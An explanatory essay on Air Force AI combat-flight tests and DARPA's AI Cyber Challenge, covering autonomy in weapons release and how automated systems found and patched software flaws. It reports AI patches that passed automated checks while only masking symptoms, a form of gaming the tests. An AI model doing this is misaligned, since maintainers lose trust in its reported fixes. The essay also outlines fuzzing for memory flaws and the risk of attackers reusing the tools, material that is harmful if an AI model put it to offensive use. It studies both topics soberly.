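At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, Kendall said, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He argued that people could supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond.

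The comparison exaggerates, at least for the agents whose designs are public. Lockheed's 2020 agent acted every 20 milliseconds, which is 20,000 microseconds, and an aircraft takes time to respond to any command. The agent was still about ten times faster than a person who reacts in 0.2 seconds. Kendall is probably right that a human who has to approve each movement will lose in a nose-to-nose pass that lasts about a second.

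Kendall's argument from reaction times supports leaving the flying and aiming to software, but it is less clear that reaction times alone justify letting software decide whether to use a weapon. A commander can decide whether an aircraft is a legitimate target before the close fight begins, then let the software fly and aim. Kendall's evidence also came from tests with a known opponent, so nobody had to identify the enemy.

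In May 2024 Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour as it fought a crewed F-16. Afterwards he told Copp that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. These statements are consistent if oversight means setting the conditions in advance, but not if it means that a person approves every shot.

In the same story, Copp quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross's warning about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Critics of autonomous weapons see speed as part of the problem, since a person who can't intervene in time has little real control. Kendall replied that the United States would be at risk without such aircraft and said, "At this point, we have to have it."

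Official policy for the Air Force's new uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, is stricter than his remark about trust. The jets are designed to maneuver by themselves but take direction from crewed fighters. On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that one of them, the YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. General Dale White said in it that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

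How much control this leaves the operator depends on the parameters. Approving one missile against one identified aircraft is a specific human decision, while approving attacks on anything hostile in an area for the next ten minutes would leave far more to the software. The policy may also be harder to follow in war, when an enemy could jam the link between the operator and the jet.

### Live sensors and longer ranges

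The X-62A now does some of what the simulator did for the agents in 2020. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed a Defense One report that AI aboard the aircraft had evaded a simulated missile. In April, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reported that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights.

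Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* added, citing test wing spokesman Chase Kohler, that human operators had locked onto the target in the earlier dogfights while the AI flew the plane, whereas in April the AI locked on by itself. The AI therefore had less human help than earlier agents, although a single training jet is much easier to deal with than an enemy using decoys. Neither outlet reported how many intercepts the agent attempted, so the figure of 27 does not give a success rate.

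A parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stronger safety rules to keep an aircraft within limits set by its operators, as Kohler explained in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force is also fitting the X-62A with a new radar, more computing power and better data links. Installation and some limited flights are due by the end of 2026, and fuller tests are due to resume early in 2027. The organizers of a research symposium in August hoped to choose three research scenarios for the aircraft and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

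DARPA's own effort has moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control without changing the jet's core software. The kit came out of ACE. DARPA will use the converted jets, known as VENOM aircraft, in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, which deals with fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots usually know their opponents only through sensors.

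This makes the AI's task harder because the agents will have to act on incomplete and possibly false information, which agents in the 2020 simulation did not have to do. It also makes human control easier, because a person will often have longer to make a decision than in a dogfight. Two aircraft 40 miles apart that close at 1,200 miles per hour take two minutes to meet, although missiles shorten that time. James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and later managed the new program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in war and how far people can trust it.

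Kendall has said ACE influenced his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft. In 2024 the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A, built by the defense company Anduril, had flown alongside F-35 fighters. But Anduril was still working toward a demonstration of true teaming between crewed and uncrewed jets, according to *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026).

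## The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 as a public contest for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Outsiders can check its results far more thoroughly than those of the fighter tests. The finalists had to publish their code, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used the organizers' records to study why each system did well or badly. Many of the paper's contributors competed in the contest or helped run it, which gave them excellent access but also some stake in its reputation.

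### Who covered the contest

Vincent has no confirmed story on AIxCC, which DARPA launched on 9 August 2023. The known coverage from her outlet, DefenseScoop, is a podcast page, *How DARPA is looking to AI to fend off cyber vulnerabilities*, in which Elias Groll of CyberScoop interviews Perri Adams, then the contest's program manager. Vincent's nearest recent story, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026), covers a senior official's account of the training plans.

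DARPA gave reporters three chances to question officials in the week of the launch, and the White House also held a briefing. Federal News Network quoted the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, on what the AI companies would contribute. Axios' *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* (2023) described a race between defenders and attackers to use AI. Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023) made the most useful addition, noting that DARPA had started a similar contest in 2014, which DARPA's announcement did not mention.

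Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) and The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reported the final from Las Vegas. Sara Friedman covered it for Inside Defense. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* cautioned that the hard part would be using the systems in the real world.

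### Stages, prizes and partners

The contest focused on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that it forms part of roughly 80 percent of modern software stacks. Up to seven small businesses could receive funding to take part, and other teams could enter unfunded. DARPA first planned to send up to five teams to the final but later chose seven.

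The prizes totaled $29.5 million. Small businesses shared $7 million in the initial phase, each of the seven finalists won $2 million at the 2024 semifinal, and the top three teams in the 2025 final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a civilian counterpart of DARPA, collaborated on the contest because hospitals depend on the same software.

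Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied language models and technical support. For the final, each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft provided cloud credits for the semifinal and expert advice throughout. The teams called the companies' models from their own systems, and about 94 percent of their spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The organizers otherwise cut the systems off from the internet during the rounds, except for what the systems needed to build their software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

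### One flaw from start to finish

For the final, the organizers planted five similar flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a program that sends internet traffic through an encrypted proxy. All five were heap buffer overflows in one function that reads JSON, a common text format for settings and data. In a heap buffer overflow, a program reads or writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. If the function reserves room for 64 characters and copies in 80, for example, the extra 16 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters may be able to take over the program.

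A cyber reasoning system usually starts looking for such a flaw by fuzzing, which means running the code on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Before fuzzing, it builds the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. Random changes to a JSON file, for example, mostly produce nonsense that the program rejects early, so six of the seven teams had a language model read the code and write short scripts that generated better inputs.

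If one of these inputs makes the sanitizer stop the program, the system keeps the input as a proof of vulnerability. This proof shows that the flaw is real, while a code scanner's warning may be a false alarm. The sanitizer also reports where the program failed, and the system gives this report and the relevant code to a language model and asks for a patch. Here the patch only needs to add a boundary check, so that the function compares the text's length with the available space before copying it.

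The system then applies the patch, rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tight loop, because the first patch often fails and the model has to try again.

The five overflows differed only in their line numbers, and some systems wrongly treated them as a single flaw. But three systems identified the repeated mistake and fixed every instance of it, including overflows they had never triggered.

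### How the scoring worked

DARPA (2025) gave a patch three times the weight of finding a flaw, since a patch saves a developer more work. Zhang and colleagues list the points:

- 3 to 6 for a patch
- 1 to 2 for an input that triggers a flaw
- 0.5 to 1 for judging whether a code scanner's warning is valid
- −7 to 7 for a bundle, which links the findings that belong to the same flaw

Speed mattered because an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. For accuracy, the organizers cut a system's total on each challenge according to the share of its submissions that were correct. At 90 percent correct the cut was negligible, at 50 percent it was 6 percent, and at 40 percent it was 13 percent. These figures fit the multiplier

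1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. Leaving bundles aside, a system that triggered and patched a flaw at once would earn 8 points. If half its submissions on that challenge were wrong, it would keep 7.5. If it waited until the deadline instead and made no mistakes, it would earn only 4. The rules therefore punished slowness much more than moderate inaccuracy, although in real use a maintainer has to read every bad patch.

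Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, lost 16.3 points to an accuracy penalty for repeated errors. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, a small New York security company. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second.

### The results

DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems in the semifinal on versions of five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite3. Together, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws (37 percent of the total) and patched 15 (25 percent). They also found one real bug in SQLite3.

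In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won easily. The table gives points after penalties, and its totals include points for bundles and scanner warnings.

| Team | Triggering flaws | Patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
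| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, with 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. Daily Security Review's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* is one article that gives those percentages. The contest's administrator later corrected the total to 63. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so both percentages rose.

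DARPA's announcement still contains one error. It describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but the figure is a share of all the planted flaws. Of the flaws they identified, teams patched 80 percent in the final (43 of 54) and 68 percent in the semifinal (15 of 22). The increase from 25 to 68 percent therefore came mostly from finding more flaws. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different software and rules.

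DARPA also reported 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. These flaws are arguably the best evidence from the contest, because the organizers didn't choose their type or location.

DARPA's total of 54 million lines of code presumably counts the same code again whenever a project appeared in another challenge. The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain about 9.6 million lines. Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines, appeared seven times.

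The average cost of about $152 per task is also hard to interpret. DARPA compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But companies pay bounties for confirmed flaws, and a contest task might not produce one. The figure presumably also leaves out the cost of two years of engineering.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability, so the ranking is a limited measure of their AI. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a software bug, although it came second at triggering flaws. In the researchers' laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language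 model. It did much worse on Java programs, finding only 4 of 23.

### What a passing patch shows

If a patch passes the checks, the known input no longer crashes the program and the program still passes its tests. Other inputs might trigger the same flaw, and the patch might have broken something the tests don't cover.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass the automatic checks. They gave two AI agents a crashing input and a crash report for each planted flaw, then had two experts review the patches that passed every check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches (38 percent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from a simpler patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. The complete systems of the two leading teams did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong. The simpler agent ran on a model from February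 2025, so current agents may well make fewer mistakes, but the weakness in the tests remains.

One bad patch, for a shadowsocks overflow, stopped the crash but added a stray command that made part of the function unreachable. Other patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations, which hides the symptom without fixing the cause. A patch to an image library gave edge pixels the wrong colors.

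In the final, the organizers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, a safeguard that a lone developer lacks. *PatchBench* (2026), a newer test of AI patching, goes further. It generates variants of the original crashing input, along with harmless inputs that pass through the repaired code, and compares the patched program's behavior with that of a version containing a known good patch. This catches patches that block only the original input. The comparison isn't possible for a newly discovered flaw, because no known good patch exists yet.

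### Helping attackers

A cyber reasoning system produces inputs that break software, and all seven finalists' systems are public. An attacker could remove the part that patches flaws and keep the rest. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools also created "a potential advantage for attackers".

The organizers and finalists who wrote with Zhang acknowledge the risk, but reply that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which helps defenders fix software before attackers exploit it. They kept details of the real flaws private while maintainers worked on fixes, normally for up to 90 days. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that adversaries were already using AI and that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge".

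This argument works well for software that updates quickly, but much of the infrastructure DARPA wanted to protect is updated slowly. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H cited industry data, reported by CyberScoop, showing that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install an available patch. Writing the patch in 45 minutes, the average in the final, barely shortens the overall delay. Publishing a patch can even help attackers in the meantime, because it shows them where the flaw is.

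By 2026 the concern had mostly moved beyond DARPA's tools. In March, three security leaders told Otto that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In August, more than 100 companies, including all four of DARPA's AI partners, warned of a narrow "defenders' window" before AI-powered attacks became more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

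### In use in 2026

The systems are in use, mostly by the teams that built them. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to important real-world software. By the end of that phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, found the published code much harder to use. They examined all seven systems and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a Microsoft cloud environment that the organizers had shut down. The researchers built a framework that runs such systems on local computers and moved Atlantis to it. The converted system found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects,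 so the main obstacle was the infrastructure around the AI.

Infrastructure companies have been slow to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Some organizations thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices, though it had to build an entirely new system for the project. The military is also a customer of Theori, whose system is called Xint. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (September 2026) announced work on messaging apps used in military communications.

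Finding flaws without fixing them has become a nuisance. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed their reviewers. This makes the contest's emphasis on proof and patches look sensible.

General-purpose models have also reduced the need for elaborate systems like those in the contest. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it said the model was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious flaws. Nighswander called it "very cool" but familiar. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued that the finalists' tools were far cheaper, since a company might spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and get little of value. Both work for companies that built rival tools, which relied on commercial models during the contest.

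Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to let builders simplify their systems, but they would keep conventional tools such as fuzzers to check the models' work. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron have already used Claude and OpenAI models to find a serious flaw in a widely used image decoder. Johnson (2026) reported in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* that the flaw had exposed Meta's main products and an OpenAI software repository to attack before developers patched it.
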